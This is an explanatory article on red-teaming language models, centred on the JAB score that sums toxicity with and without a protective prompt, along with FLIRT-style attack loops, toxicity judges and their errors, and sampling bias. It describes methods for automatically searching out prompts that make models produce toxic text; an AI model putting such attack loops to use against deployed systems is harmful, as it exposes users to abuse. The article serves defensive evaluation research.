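# Scoring adversarial prompts by the toxicity they cause with and without a protective prompt

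## Testing language models with adversarial prompts and protective instructions

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately attacking a system to find its faults before an attacker or an ordinary user does. For a language model, this means trying to make it produce harmful output, such as insults, hate speech, fake news or help with a crime. Testers call the model under attack the target model. An adversarial prompt is an input that a person writes, or a program generates, to elicit such output. A judge, which may be a person, a classifier or another language model, then decides how harmful the output is. Researchers usually report the results as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of adversarial prompts whose outputs the judge counts as harmful. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) found ASR in 66 of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed.

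An attack success rate (ASR) describes a batch of prompts. Scoring a single prompt is harder because the output also depends on the rest of the target model's input. Developers who build a language model into a product usually give it instructions about how to behave, and these may stop one prompt from producing toxic output but not another. To capture the difference, a tester can send the same prompt with and without a protective instruction and compute one score from the toxicity of the two outputs. Toxicity here means, roughly, rude or disrespectful language of the kind that drives people out of a discussion. The clearest statement of such a score is in *JAB* (joint adversarial prompting and belief augmentation), a short paper from Amazon by Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues (2023).

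### The same question with and without a protective prompt

A protective prompt is an instruction meant to keep a model's output harmless. It usually goes in the system prompt, which is text that the developer places before the user's message and that the user normally does not see. The system prompt can also set the model's role and tone or list subjects to avoid. A protective prompt can instead go directly before the user's text, which is the simplest method and the one Mehrabi and colleagues use.

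In a mild, invented example, a user types, "My brother-in-law has burnt the Sunday roast again. Write him a message that leaves no doubt what I think of his cooking." Without a protective prompt, the model might write a page of abuse. The tester then sends the same request with one line in front of it, "Keep every reply courteous and do not insult anyone", and the model might write a bit of teasing and an offer to cook next week. On a toxicity scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (toxic), the judge might give the abuse 0.6 and the teasing 0.1.

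Testers send the same adversarial prompt with the protective prompt (the defended condition) and without it (the undefended condition). "Undefended" means only that the protective prompt is missing. Many chat models have been trained to decline certain requests, and that training applies in both conditions. Among the target models in JAB, Falcon Instruct was trained to follow instructions, while GPT-Neo, an older and smaller model, was not.

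### From hand-written tests to a feedback loop

Researchers wrote the earliest tests by hand, either composing questions one at a time or filling in templates, which limited the number and variety of failures they found. Microsoft, for example, had prepared its chatbot Tay for many kinds of abuse but still had to withdraw it after hostile users got it to send racist and sexual tweets to more than 50,000 followers.

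Manual testing can still be fairly large in scale. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 crowdworkers to converse with Anthropic's models and collected 38,961 attacks. The study includes an early comparison with and without a protective text. The team gave a plain model one example conversation, just enough to make it behave as a chatbot, and gave another model fourteen examples meant to make it helpful, honest and harmless. Workers did not know which model they were talking to. The fourteen examples made no significant difference to how hard the model was to attack. This surprised the team, because their earlier tests on fixed questions had found such prompting to be an effective safety measure. However, workers made up new attacks for each model, so the results of the same attack cannot be compared across the two conditions.

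A few months earlier, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, had used a second language model, the red model, to write the tests. The red model generates test questions, the target model answers them, and a classifier picks out the offensive answers. The target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. The red model first generated half a million questions without any examples to imitate, and 18,444 of the replies (3.7%) were offensive. Training the red model further, with a reward for each offensive reply, raised the rate above 40%, but by then the training had converged on one weak spot, and 78% of the questions contained the same word.

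Gopher behaved as a chatbot only because a hand-written text preceded every conversation, so all these attacks targeted a model that already had instructions. Perez and colleagues suggested several repairs, including having people improve that text by hand.

*FLIRT* (Mehrabi, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) then reduced the computation needed to search for attacks by not training the red model. FLIRT, short for feedback loop in-context red teaming, relies on the ability of language models to continue a list of examples with another item of the same kind. The red model receives a handful of example prompts and generates a new one, the target model responds, and a classifier judges the response. That judgment determines whether the new prompt enters the list. In the variant that JAB later adopted, a new prompt replaces the weakest example if it scores higher. After several hundred rounds, the list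 may hold much stronger prompts than those a person first supplied. FLIRT was tested mainly on image generators, with a smaller test on text.

### Beliefs, and how a model generates them

A loop that improves attacks can also improve defences. In this literature, a "belief" is a protective prompt, typically one that a language model has written, and not something a model holds to be true. *BELIEVE* (Bauer, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2024) defines a belief as an instruction in ordinary language that agrees with human values, such as "Only generate responses that promote equality and diversity toward people with different backgrounds."

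They worked with instructions because many users can reach a language model only through an interface. These users can change the input but not the model's weights, the numbers set by training. Writing good instructions by hand takes long rounds of trial and error, most of which BELIEVE automates.

The loop starts by giving a small language model four hand-written seed beliefs and an instruction to write more like them. The model generates a new belief, which the system attaches to a set of evaluation prompts, chosen because they tend to bring out social bias, and sends to the target model. A sentiment classifier labels each response positive, negative or neutral, and the belief's score is the share of neutral responses. If that score is higher than the lowest on the list, the new belief replaces the lowest-scoring one. After 100 rounds, people review the best candidates, keep those that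 make sense, and try them on a larger set of prompts before the final test.

BELIEVE therefore dealt with bias, measured by sentiment, and only JAB dealt with toxicity. BELIEVE's results were mixed. On OPT-IML, a model trained to follow instructions, the generated belief lowered the share of negative text from 11.7% to 9.2% for prompts about gender and from 18.3% to 13.9% for prompts about political ideology. For race, the negative share rose from 13.8% to 24.0%, even though the neutral share, which the loop was maximising, also rose, from 28.2% to 35.0%. On a larger model, AlexaTM, the negative share for race fell from 13.3% to 7.2%. Bauer and colleagues saw no improvement for religion anywhere.

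Some beliefs scored well but were irrelevant, such as "note all definitions with the most useful information first", which was one of the final beliefs for gender. The researchers therefore advise that a person check every belief before use.

In another test, ChatGPT named famous people in each of 30 professions, once with a belief about equality and diversity placed before the request and once without it. Three annotators compared the pairs of lists. For race, they preferred the list made with the belief in 83.3% of cases and never preferred the one made without it. For gender, nearly half the pairs were ties.

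JAB, from November 2023, combines the two loops. It builds on an anonymous version of the BELIEVE paper that circulated in 2023, before the paper appeared in June 2024. In each of 100 rounds, the red model produces one adversarial prompt and the belief generator produces one belief. Each is tested against the best or latest output of the other model. An adversarial prompt's score is the toxicity it causes when it follows the strongest current belief, plus a weighted share of the toxicity it causes alone. Mehrabi and colleagues wanted to see the prompt's own effect, however good the defence had become, and how the attacks develop as the beliefs improve.

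Amazon has since adapted FLIRT's attack method to supplement human red teams in testing its Nova models (Amazon, 2025). People identify the seed prompts, a red model generates variations, and the successful ones are used in the next round. The tests cover several languages and multi-turn conversations. Amazon also uses the method to find false refusals of harmless requests. That check matters for any protective prompt, since a model that refuses everything would never produce toxic text. Amazon doesn't describe any comparison of results with and without a protective prompt.

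*FERRET* (Mehrabi, Albiero and colleagues, 2026) searches for effective opening prompts much as FLIRT does, then extends each one into a conversation that can mix text and images. Mehrabi, now at Meta, also led the work on FLIRT and JAB. FERRET's method does not center on a protective prompt either.

### Three uses of a score

Wan and colleagues note that people use red-teaming results to compare attack methods, the robustness of models, and defences. The feedback loops also use scores to choose prompts during a search. A score that works well for one of these purposes can work poorly for another.

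During a search, the score only has to rank candidates. FLIRT's loop checks whether a new prompt scores higher than the weakest one on its list, so it doesn't matter if the judge scores everything slightly too high. Random error also does limited damage. When Mehrabi and colleagues flipped up to a fifth of the classifiers' verdicts in their image experiments, the search that selected by score still found more effective prompts than its rivals. Consistently overrating certain kinds of prompts is more harmful, because the loop will collect those prompts. JAB uses its two-condition score for this kind of search, to decide which adversarial prompts stay on the red model's list.

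When the score is used to compare attacks, its size matters, so the target model, the judge and the condition must be the same for every attack. In FLIRT's text experiment, the four versions of the loop drew toxic responses from GPT-Neo with 38.8% to 52.4% of their prompts, compared with 9.9% for a method taken from Perez and colleagues. A comparison can mislead if the set-ups differ. FERRET reached an attack success rate of 21.7% on Meta's Llama Maverick and FLIRT only 12.8%, but FERRET had three turns of conversation and FLIRT had one. When limited to a single turn, FERRET reached 13.7%, so most of its lead came from the longer conversations.

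In *ToxiPrompt*, Lee and Lee (2026) switch off system prompts for all the attacks they compare. This is fair to the attacks, but the resulting ranking was measured without a protective prompt, and adding one could change it. A related comparison suggests that the choice of judge could also change the ranking. When Wan and colleagues ran eight judges over the same outputs, two of the judges differed on which of two models was more vulnerable.

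When the score is used to judge a protective prompt, or belief, lower is better. Mehrabi and colleagues let a new red model attack each target for 1,000 rounds. Without a belief, 46.2% of GPT-Neo's outputs were toxic, compared with 0.1% with the best belief from JAB. For Falcon Instruct, the figures were 15.1% and 1.6%. These are large effects, but the red model adjusts its prompts to the target's responses, so the attacks were not identical in the defended and undefended runs.

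A second test, unlike the first, held the prompts fixed, using about 100,000 items from RealToxicityPrompts, a public collection of sentence openings that tend to lead models into toxic text. The same kind of belief reduced GPT-Neo's toxicity from 3.5% to 2.0%. Both the reduction and the starting level were much smaller than in the first test. With the belief from the older BELIEVE method, toxicity was 4.4%, higher than with no protective prompt.

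## How the toxicity of an output is turned into a number

Reporting that 2.0% of GPT-Neo's outputs were toxic requires choosing a definition of toxicity, a judge to apply it, a cutoff and a number of samples. Different choices could produce a different figure for the same model and prompts.

For years, the usual tool for scoring toxicity was Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. JAB used it too. It gives a short text a toxicity score from 0 to 1, and has separate scores for insults, profanity, threats, attacks on identity and sexually explicit text. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and would probably make someone leave the conversation. This definition covers how a reader would react to a comment, but not whether the information in it is dangerous.

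### Toxicity, harm, compliance and refusal

Red-teaming papers often measure whether an output could cause harm, or whether the model complied with a harmful request, rather than how toxic the output is. The crudest judges only check that the output contains no stock refusal phrase, such as "I'm sorry" or "I cannot".

Suppose a user asks how to get into a neighbour's house while the neighbour is away. One model politely gives working instructions. Another replies, "Work it out yourself, you lazy oaf." A third replies, "I can't help with breaking into a house or disabling an alarm."

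| Output | Toxic | Harmful | Complies with the request | Free of refusal phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, usable instructions | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An insult with no instructions | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| A refusal that mentions break-ins and alarms | No | No | No | No |

A toxicity classifier would rate the polite instructions as non-toxic, although they are the only dangerous output of the three. Checking for refusal phrases would count the insult as a successful attack. The refusal is harmless by every definition, but a judge may still flag it for mentioning a break-in.

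Wan and colleagues ran into the first of these problems with a toxicity classifier called ToxiGuardrail. They gave it 1,040 outputs, including 48 that a human reader had marked as successful attacks. It flagged three outputs but none of the 48, because most of those gave harmful instructions in ordinary language. They left the classifier out of their main comparison. A toxicity judge is a reasonable choice for JAB, which tests for abusive text, but its scores are weak evidence of whether a protective prompt also stops dangerous instructions.

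A model can also comply with a harmful request without producing anything harmful. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used set of red-teaming tests, count an attack as successful if the model clearly tried to do what the request asked. Malicious code counts even if it doesn't run, so that a model's safety measures are measured separately from its programming skill. Wan and colleagues apply the same rule to serious requests, such as those about weapons or hacking. For less serious ones, such as requests for fake news, they also require that the output could plausibly cause harm, so an obvious joke doesn't count as a success. One of their models agreed to a request about a bomb but then gave a recipe for sauce, so it neither refused nor complied.

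Sometimes the request itself is harmless. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) looked through 160 "harmful" prompts from an earlier study and found questions such as how to use adult dating apps successfully. Of the ten prompts about political activities, they thought only one would clearly break OpenAI's policy if a model answered it. The earlier study reported success rates of 31% to 52% for these prompts without any attack, which may reflect the prompts more than the models.

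### Scores, cutoffs and rates

Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, interpret a Perspective score of 0.8 as an 80% chance that the text is toxic, because Jigsaw had calibrated the model. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, disagree, noting that Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real collection of text. They argue that the score reflects the classifier's confidence if half of all texts are assumed to be toxic, and doesn't correspond to how severe a comment is or how many people would object to it.

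The objection matters for any score that adds or averages toxicities. Such a score treats a rise from 0.1 to 0.3 as equal to a rise from 0.6 to 0.8, which Perspective's scale doesn't guarantee. The toxicities can still rank outputs usefully, which is most of what a search needs.

The judge may also be less accurate on text from a language model. Gehman and colleagues checked Perspective against their own judgments, using 100 documents from the web and 100 outputs from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Agreement was 88% on the web documents, with a correlation of 0.83, and 80% on the GPT-2 outputs, with a correlation of 0.65.

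To calculate a rate, testers use a cutoff, or threshold, to label each output as toxic or not based on its score. Mehrabi and colleagues used 0.5 for every classifier in FLIRT. Gehman and colleagues also used 0.5, although their article is inconsistent about whether a score of exactly 0.5 counts as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues found that other researchers chose cutoffs such as 0.7 and often didn't report them.

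A cutoff discards much of the information in a score. With a cutoff of 0.5, a protective prompt that lowers an output's score from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no improvement, while one that lowers it from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as a complete success. The choice of cutoff can also change the result. One of the judges in Wan and colleagues' comparison rated outputs from 1 to 5. The attack success rate was 4.6% with a cutoff of 3 and 1.3% when only a rating of 5 counted. Another judge used a scale from 0 to 10 and gave nearly the same rate at every cutoff, because its ratings clustered at the two ends.

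Mazeika and colleagues give what is now the standard formula for the attack success rate:

ASR(y, g, f) = (1/N) × Σ c(f_T(xᵢ), y)

Here y is the behaviour the tester is trying to elicit, and g is the attack method, which produces N test prompts, x₁ to x_N. The target model f answers each prompt with an output of T tokens (words or pieces of words). The classifier c gives 1 if the output shows the behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. For toxicity, c gives 1 when the score passes the cutoff. The formula adds up the ones and divides by N, so if 12 of 40 prompts succeed, the ASR is 30%.

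To compare the defended and undefended conditions, a tester calculates this rate for each, using the same prompts, classifier and output length. Mazeika and colleagues found that changing the output length could shift the attack success rate by up to 30% when the judge matched set phrases, and they fixed the length at 512 tokens.

They also warn against grading a method with the same classifier used to optimise it, because the attack may only get better at fooling that classifier. FLIRT's text experiment has this weakness, since it used the ToxiGen classifier both to select which prompts to keep and to measure the final share of toxic responses.

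### How many samples a score needs

Language models usually choose each token partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a toxic output on one run and a harmless one on the next. Mazeika and colleagues avoid this by having the model always choose the most probable next token. The output is then repeatable, but it is only one of many that users might see.

The alternative is to sample several outputs and accept some error. Suppose that 30% of a model's outputs to a certain prompt are toxic, and a tester draws 25 of them. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the measured rate and the true one, is

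√(0.3 × 0.7 / 25) ≈ 0.092

or about 9 percentage points. Measured rates of 21% or 39% would be quite ordinary, and about one test in twenty would land outside the range from 12% to 48%. A two-condition test has this error in both halves. If both true rates are near 30%, the difference between the measured rates has a standard error of about 13 points, so an apparent improvement of 10 points could easily be chance. Drawing 100 outputs per condition would halve these errors. With a single output per condition, they would be five times as large as with 25.

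Averaging over many prompts makes an overall rate much steadier, but it doesn't make an individual prompt's score any steadier. In a feedback loop, a prompt can therefore get onto the list because of one lucky output.

Researchers who care about the worst output often report the expected maximum toxicity. Gehman and colleagues drew 25 outputs for each prompt, kept the highest toxicity score and averaged these maxima over all prompts. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual set of tests, writes the measure as

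EMT = (1/|P|) × Σ maxᵢ t(f(p))

where P is the set of prompts, t is the toxicity score, and the maximum runs over the outputs drawn for each prompt p. Gehman and colleagues also reported the toxicity probability, the share of prompts that produced at least one toxic output in 25 attempts. For GPT-2, even prompts that were not themselves toxic had an expected maximum of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 48%.

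Both measures rise with the number of samples. When GPT-2 generated text without a prompt, its expected maximum toxicity was 0.44 over 25 outputs and 0.65 over 100. Results from *RealToxicityPrompts*, which uses 25 outputs per prompt, therefore can't be compared directly with those from *PolygloToxicityPrompts*, which uses ten.

Counting prompts that succeed at least once can also make a good defence look weak. Suppose a protective prompt cuts the share of toxic outputs from 30% to 10%. The chance of at least one toxic output in 25 falls only from almost 100% to 93%. That 93% is the relevant figure if the concern is a persistent attacker who can try 25 times, but for an ordinary user who asks once, the defence has removed two thirds of the risk.

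Chouldechova and colleagues found a published comparison that mixed the two kinds of rate. One attack, with a reported success rate of 89%, was scored on the best of 392 outputs per prompt, while the other, at 31%, was scored on a single output. With 392 attempts, a prompt that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. They then sent each request to a Llama 2 chat model 50 times, with no attack and with the randomness set high. At least one output succeeded for 83% of the requests. The best attack in an earlier study had reached 88% on the same model, although with a slightly different judge. The number of attempts therefore has to be the same with and without the protective prompt.

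### Eight judges, one set of outputs

More samples won't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. Wan and colleagues studied where judges' standards come from and how much they matter. Of the 76 red-teaming papers they reviewed, only five developed their own definition of harm and 23 gave none. Most of the rest took a definition from earlier work or left it to the judge model.

The experiment used 520 harmful requests from a public dataset called AdvBench and applied two attacks to two of Meta's models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One attack, GCG, attaches a computed string of characters to the request. The other, refusal-direction ablation, alters the model's internal workings so that it refuses less. Eight judges assessed all 2,080 resulting outputs. The judges were a list of 37 refusal phrases, three safety classifiers, and four versions of GPT-4o, an OpenAI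 model, each given different instructions. The first author also labelled the 1,040 GCG outputs by hand, without seeing the judges' verdicts.

GCG succeeded on 4.2% of requests to Llama-2 and 5.0% of those to Llama-3, according to the human labels. The judges' figures ranged from 1.9% (the HarmBench classifier) to 7.7% (OpenAI's moderation service), both for the same 520 Llama-3 outputs.

All eight judges rejected 918 of the 1,040 GCG outputs and accepted ten. They split on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 attacks that the human reader had marked as successful. Agreement with the human labels, measured by Cohen's kappa (1 for perfect agreement, 0 for no better than chance), was 0.81 for the best judge, a GPT-4o prompt with written criteria, and 0.21 for OpenAI's service.

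Which model appeared weaker also depended on the judge. The HarmBench classifier gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's service gave 3.5% and 7.7%. Only the difference measured by OpenAI's service remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons, and the human labels showed little difference between the models.

The HarmBench classifier missed 16 of the 26 successful attacks on Llama-3, and 14 of those involved misinformation, such as fake news or reviews. OpenAI's service flagged 34 Llama-3 outputs that the human reader had rejected. According to the list of refusal phrases, 32 of these were refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The service scores the output without the request, so it can flag a refusal as dangerous because it mentions a bomb.

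Refusal-direction ablation had a far higher success rate than GCG under all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points depending on the judge. The evidence is limited to English requests, two fairly small models and one human annotator. Wan and colleagues call their labels a reference point and don't claim they are the truth.

For a two-condition score, the trouble with refusals is the most worrying result. A protective prompt is likely to produce more refusals, so a judge that flags refusals will overstate toxicity in the defended condition and make the defence look weaker than it is. This is an inference, since Wan and colleagues didn't compare outputs with and without a protective prompt. A formula from Chouldechova and colleagues shows how it would work:

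expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

The true success rate is α. TPR, the true positive rate, is the share of successful attacks that the judge catches, and FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successful. Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to compare models. In one of their examples, two models have the same true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it makes different kinds of mistakes on each, so the measured rates are 60% and 46%.

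The same can happen between two conditions on one model. Suppose a protective prompt lowers the true rate of toxic outputs from 30% to 5%, and the judge catches 90% of toxic outputs in both conditions. Without the protective prompt, the judge wrongly flags 2% of harmless outputs. With it, the model refuses more often, and the judge wrongly flags 10%. The measured rates are then 28.4% and 14.0%, a drop of 14.4 points instead of the true 25.

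Perspective may be less prone to this than a judge trained to detect weapons, because it detects rude language. But Hartmann and colleagues recall that in Jigsaw's early tests, the sentence "I am a gay man" scored as toxic merely because it named an identity. A refusal to insult a group could get a higher score for the same reason. Perspective can also score text too low, since it often misses hatred that depends on background knowledge. If a protective prompt makes hostile text more polite without making it less hostile, the score may fall too far.

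Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors separately for each model and attack. By the same reasoning, a two-condition test should report the judge's errors separately for outputs produced with and without the protective prompt. A person could read a sample of outputs from each condition and count the judge's mistakes.

### The end of Perspective API

Jigsaw will shut down Perspective after 31 December 2026 and won't offer direct help with moving to another tool, according to its *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw attributes the closure to advances in AI and lower demand for a separate tool of this kind. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study Perspective, including 61 that use it to evaluate language models.

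Results from Perspective were already hard to repeat because Jigsaw retrained the model without publishing a full record of changes or letting researchers keep using an older version. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues measured the effect in *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023). In February 2023 they used Perspective to rescore the RealToxicityPrompts collection, which had first been scored before September 2020. The number of prompts rated toxic fell from 21,744 to 11,676, although the text had not changed.

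Pozzobon and colleagues also rescored the outputs behind HELM, a public comparison that then covered 37 language models. The benchmark was only about six months old, but the toxicity figures of 13 models changed. One OpenAI model, text-curie-001, moved from 35th place to 23rd even though its outputs were the same. They advise researchers to rescore old outputs before comparing them with new ones, and to record the date of scoring. If the scorer is updated after the undefended outputs are scored but before the defended ones are, the resulting change could be mistaken for an effect of the protective prompt, so it is safest to score both sets together.

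Rescoring will be impossible after the shutdown, and Hartmann and colleagues conclude that benchmarks that depend on Perspective will become irreproducible. Anyone who repeats JAB will need another judge, and any difference from the 2023 figures could come from the new judge as easily as from the models. As a fixed point of comparison, Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million pieces of text from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these to check how closely a new judge matches Perspective, but not to score new outputs.

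Hartmann and colleagues don't think any existing classifier is an adequate successor to Perspective. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative, was trained on Jigsaw's data and scores profanity as toxic whatever the tone or intent. OpenAI's moderation service is free, but the underlying model can change without notice, much as Perspective's did. Llama Guard lets the tester define harm in a prompt, so the results depend on the wording. For new work, they recommend human labels where possible, or calibrated classifiers with published weights and a fixed version. Researchers who use a language model as the judge should also publish its settings and instructions.

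## The score that adds toxicity with and without the protective prompt

Mehrabi and colleagues write JAB's two-condition score as

Score(a) = F(G(b* ‖ a)) + λ₁ × F(G(a))

Here a is the adversarial prompt, b* is the belief with the highest score on the belief generator's current list, and b* ‖ a is the belief followed by the prompt. G returns the target model's output for a text, and F returns the judge's toxicity score for that output, from 0 to 1. The first term is the defended toxicity, and the second is the undefended toxicity multiplied by the weight λ₁.

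The score ranges from 0 to 1 + λ₁. Mehrabi and colleagues set λ₁ to 1, which gives a range from 0 to 2 and weights the two conditions equally. The invented request about the burnt roast, with a toxicity of 0.1 after the protective prompt and 0.6 without it, would score 0.7. F scores only the outputs, so a prompt full of insults gets 0 if the model answers it politely both times.

### FLIRT's rule for keeping prompts

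The score affects the red model only through the model's list of examples. In JAB, as in FLIRT, this list has five entries: a task instruction and four example prompts.

In FLIRT, Mehrabi and colleagues decide whether a new prompt joins by scoring the whole list, X:

Score(X) = Σ λᵢ × Oᵢ(X)

Each Oᵢ is an objective and λᵢ is its weight. One objective is effectiveness, or how unsafe the resulting outputs are. Others reward variety among the prompts or mild wording in them. The loop compares the current list with every list it could make by replacing one old prompt with the new one, and it keeps the highest-scoring list for the next round. With four examples in the list, there are five lists to compare.

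If the objective is effectiveness alone, a list's score is the sum of its prompts' scores, so the loop doesn't have to compare whole lists. Replacing an example changes the total by the new prompt's score minus the old one's. The best swap therefore removes the lowest-scoring example, and it raises the total only if the new prompt scores higher than that example. JAB adopted this replacement rule. Including variety requires the full comparison because variety depends on pairs of prompts.

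JAB's score fits this scheme, with defended toxicity (weight 1) and undefended toxicity (weight λ₁) as its two objectives. Both are measured for each prompt separately, so the simple replacement rule works. FLIRT's earlier score for image generators added two classifiers' ratings of one image, whereas JAB's adds one classifier's ratings of two outputs.

### One round of the loop

For the red model, a round of JAB goes as follows:

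1. The red model reads its instruction and four examples and writes a new prompt.
2. The loop looks up b*, the highest-scoring belief on the belief generator's list. The belief generator also writes a new belief in this round, but that belief can't join the list until the round ends, so it can't serve as b* yet.
3. The target model responds to the new prompt with b* in front of it.
4. The target model responds to the new prompt alone.
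5. The judge scores both outputs, and the loop adds the scores, multiplying the undefended one by λ₁.
6. The loop compares the total with the lowest score on the red model's list. If the total is higher, the new prompt takes that place. If not, the list stays the same, although one version of JAB still uses the rejected prompt to test beliefs.

Scoring each adversarial prompt takes two outputs from the target model, or 200 outputs over the 100 rounds that Mehrabi and colleagues ran. Testing the beliefs takes many more outputs.

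Suppose the four examples have stored scores of 1.10, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.62. A new prompt has a defended toxicity of 0.25 and an undefended toxicity of 0.55. With λ₁ = 1, its score is

0.25 + 1 × 0.55 = 0.80

This is higher than 0.62, so the new prompt replaces the last example. It was added mainly because of its undefended output, since its defended output would count as harmless under the usual cutoff of 0.5. The stored scores are now 1.10, 0.95, 0.80 and 0.80, and their total has risen from 3.47 to 3.65. The next prompt must score above 0.80 to be added.

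The score doesn't reward variety. When Mehrabi and colleagues used effectiveness as the only objective in FLIRT, the red model sometimes found one strong prompt and kept repeating it or writing close variants. JAB's list could likewise fill up with four nearly identical prompts if each scored well.

### Different pairs with the same score

A prompt's score doesn't show how much of its toxicity came from each condition. All of these pairs add up to 1.0 when λ₁ = 1:

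| Defended toxicity | Undefended toxicity | Effect of the belief |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 1.0 | It removed all the toxicity |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | It made no difference |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | The output was far more toxic with it |

The loop ranks these three prompts equally, but a developer would want to tell them apart. The first is no threat as long as the belief is in place, while the third is dangerous only because of it.

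Scores near 0 or 2 are more informative than scores near 1. A score of 1.6 means that both toxicities are at least 0.6, since neither can exceed 1. A score of 0.3 means that neither is above 0.3. A score of 1.0 is the least informative, because the toxicity with the protective prompt could be anything from 0 to 1.

Testers can avoid the problem by recording both toxicities next to the sum, which requires no extra outputs. *ACEA* (2026), a system in which attacking and defending models compete, reports two harm scores separately. One covers what the user would see after the defence has acted, and the other covers the target model's unfiltered output. The second score differs slightly from JAB's undefended toxicity, which is measured on a separate output generated without the protective prompt. It still shows an attack's progress when the defence blocks the final response.

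*AEGIS* (2025) uses a search closer to JAB's. It develops attacks and defences together for an automated grading system, where the attacker wants a higher mark. It keeps a pool of the attacks that work best against the current best defence. However, it compares the marks with and without the attack, whereas JAB includes the attack in both measurements and removes the defence from one.

### Why the stored scores are too high

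A single lucky output can get a prompt onto the list, so the stored scores will be too high on average, even if the judge never makes a mistake.

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in business decisions in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Suppose three options are equally good, and an analyst estimates the value of each with a random error whose standard deviation is 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the three will be about 0.85 too high on average. The effect shrinks when the options differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007) put the overstatement at 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and at 0.07 when they are three apart. This corrected their 2006 article, which gave 0.22 for the first case because of a mistake in the simulation.

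Choosing from more candidates makes the winner's score more inflated. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, calculate that the best of four equally good candidates is overrated by 1.03 standard deviations, and the best of 16 by 1.77. They studied loops in which a language model rewrites its own instructions and keeps a new version if it scores better on a small set of test questions. With 16 questions, the final scores were 13 to 20 percentage points higher than the model's accuracy on 600 questions the loop had not used. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

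Some of the reported gains were not real. When Hu and Tang started the loop from an instruction that already worked well and used 16 test questions, the reported gains were 12.5 and 14.1 points on two tasks. On questions the loop had not used, accuracy fell by 2.2 points on one task and did not change on the other.

JAB can still mistake a worse prompt for a better one, even though it tests only one new prompt per round. Hu and Tang calculate that a candidate that is worse than the current version by one standard deviation of the measurement error will still appear better about 16% of the time. When it does, its measured advantage is too high by 1.53 standard deviations on average. Over 100 rounds, many such candidates have a chance to appear better.

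A simplified example shows how large the effect could be in JAB. Suppose that every prompt the red model writes has the same true average score of 0.80, so the search makes no progress at all. Let the toxicity in each condition vary from one output to the next with a standard deviation of 0.18. If the two vary independently, the standard deviation of their sum is

√(0.18² + 0.18²) ≈ 0.25

If the errors follow a normal distribution, the best four of 100 such scores average about 2.1 standard deviations above the mean. The four prompts on the list would have an average stored score of about 1.3, but new outputs from the same prompts would again average 0.80. With 25 outputs per condition, the standard deviation would fall to 0.05 and the stored average to about 0.9. Real prompts differ in strength, which reduces this gap between stored and new scores, and nobody has measured the gap in JAB.

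A lucky score can also keep out later prompts with better true averages, because FLIRT's rule compares new prompts with stored scores. An example that once got 1.10 by luck keeps that score until a higher-scoring list replaces the list it's in. Hu and Tang call this lock-in. Their results were consistent with it, although they didn't isolate it as the cause. In FLIRT, Mehrabi and colleagues had noticed that a list can go unchanged for a long time. For one of their other strategies, they added a rule that forces a replacement after four or five rounds without one.

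Evolutionary search, which also keeps a collection of the best solutions found so far, has the same problem. *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains* (2022) warns that solutions tested only once can score well by luck and replace better ones. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* (2023) retested the solutions that a standard method had kept and found that many had been kept because of luck.

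The simplest remedy is to generate new outputs for the final list in both conditions and report those scores instead of the stored ones. Hu and Tang tried a version of this with 64 unused questions, which removed the average overstatement, but individual estimates were still off by about 6 points. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) also uses held-out questions to correct the scores of prompts chosen by a search. Its errors on a set of maths questions stayed below a tenth of a percentage point.

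It is less clear that correcting the scores would improve the search itself. Hu and Tang tried several stricter rules for accepting a new version, and none beat the simple rule over whole runs. *Uncertain Quality-Diversity* got better results from retesting solutions after they joined the collection than from requiring many tests before admission, which shut out new solutions that the search could have built on. For JAB, this suggests retesting the four examples from time to time, which would take eight outputs each time.

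The overstatement doesn't affect JAB's published results, which come from separate tests run after the search. It would matter if someone quoted the stored scores as a measure of how dangerous the prompts are.

Generating new outputs doesn't remove the judge's own errors. *REPRO* (2026), a paper on automated red teaming, acknowledges that its results include such errors, because the same judge guided the search and produced the final figure.

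### Details that JAB leaves open

Anyone reproducing JAB's search has to fill in several details. The formula has one output per condition, and the paper mentions no repeats. It also doesn't give the settings that control how random the target model's outputs are. The number of outputs and these settings determine how much each score depends on chance.

The four seed prompts need scores before the first new prompt can be compared with them. An obvious choice would be to score them with the same formula and one of the seed beliefs, but Mehrabi and colleagues don't say whether they did. If the seeds started at zero instead, almost any four new prompts, however weak, would replace them.

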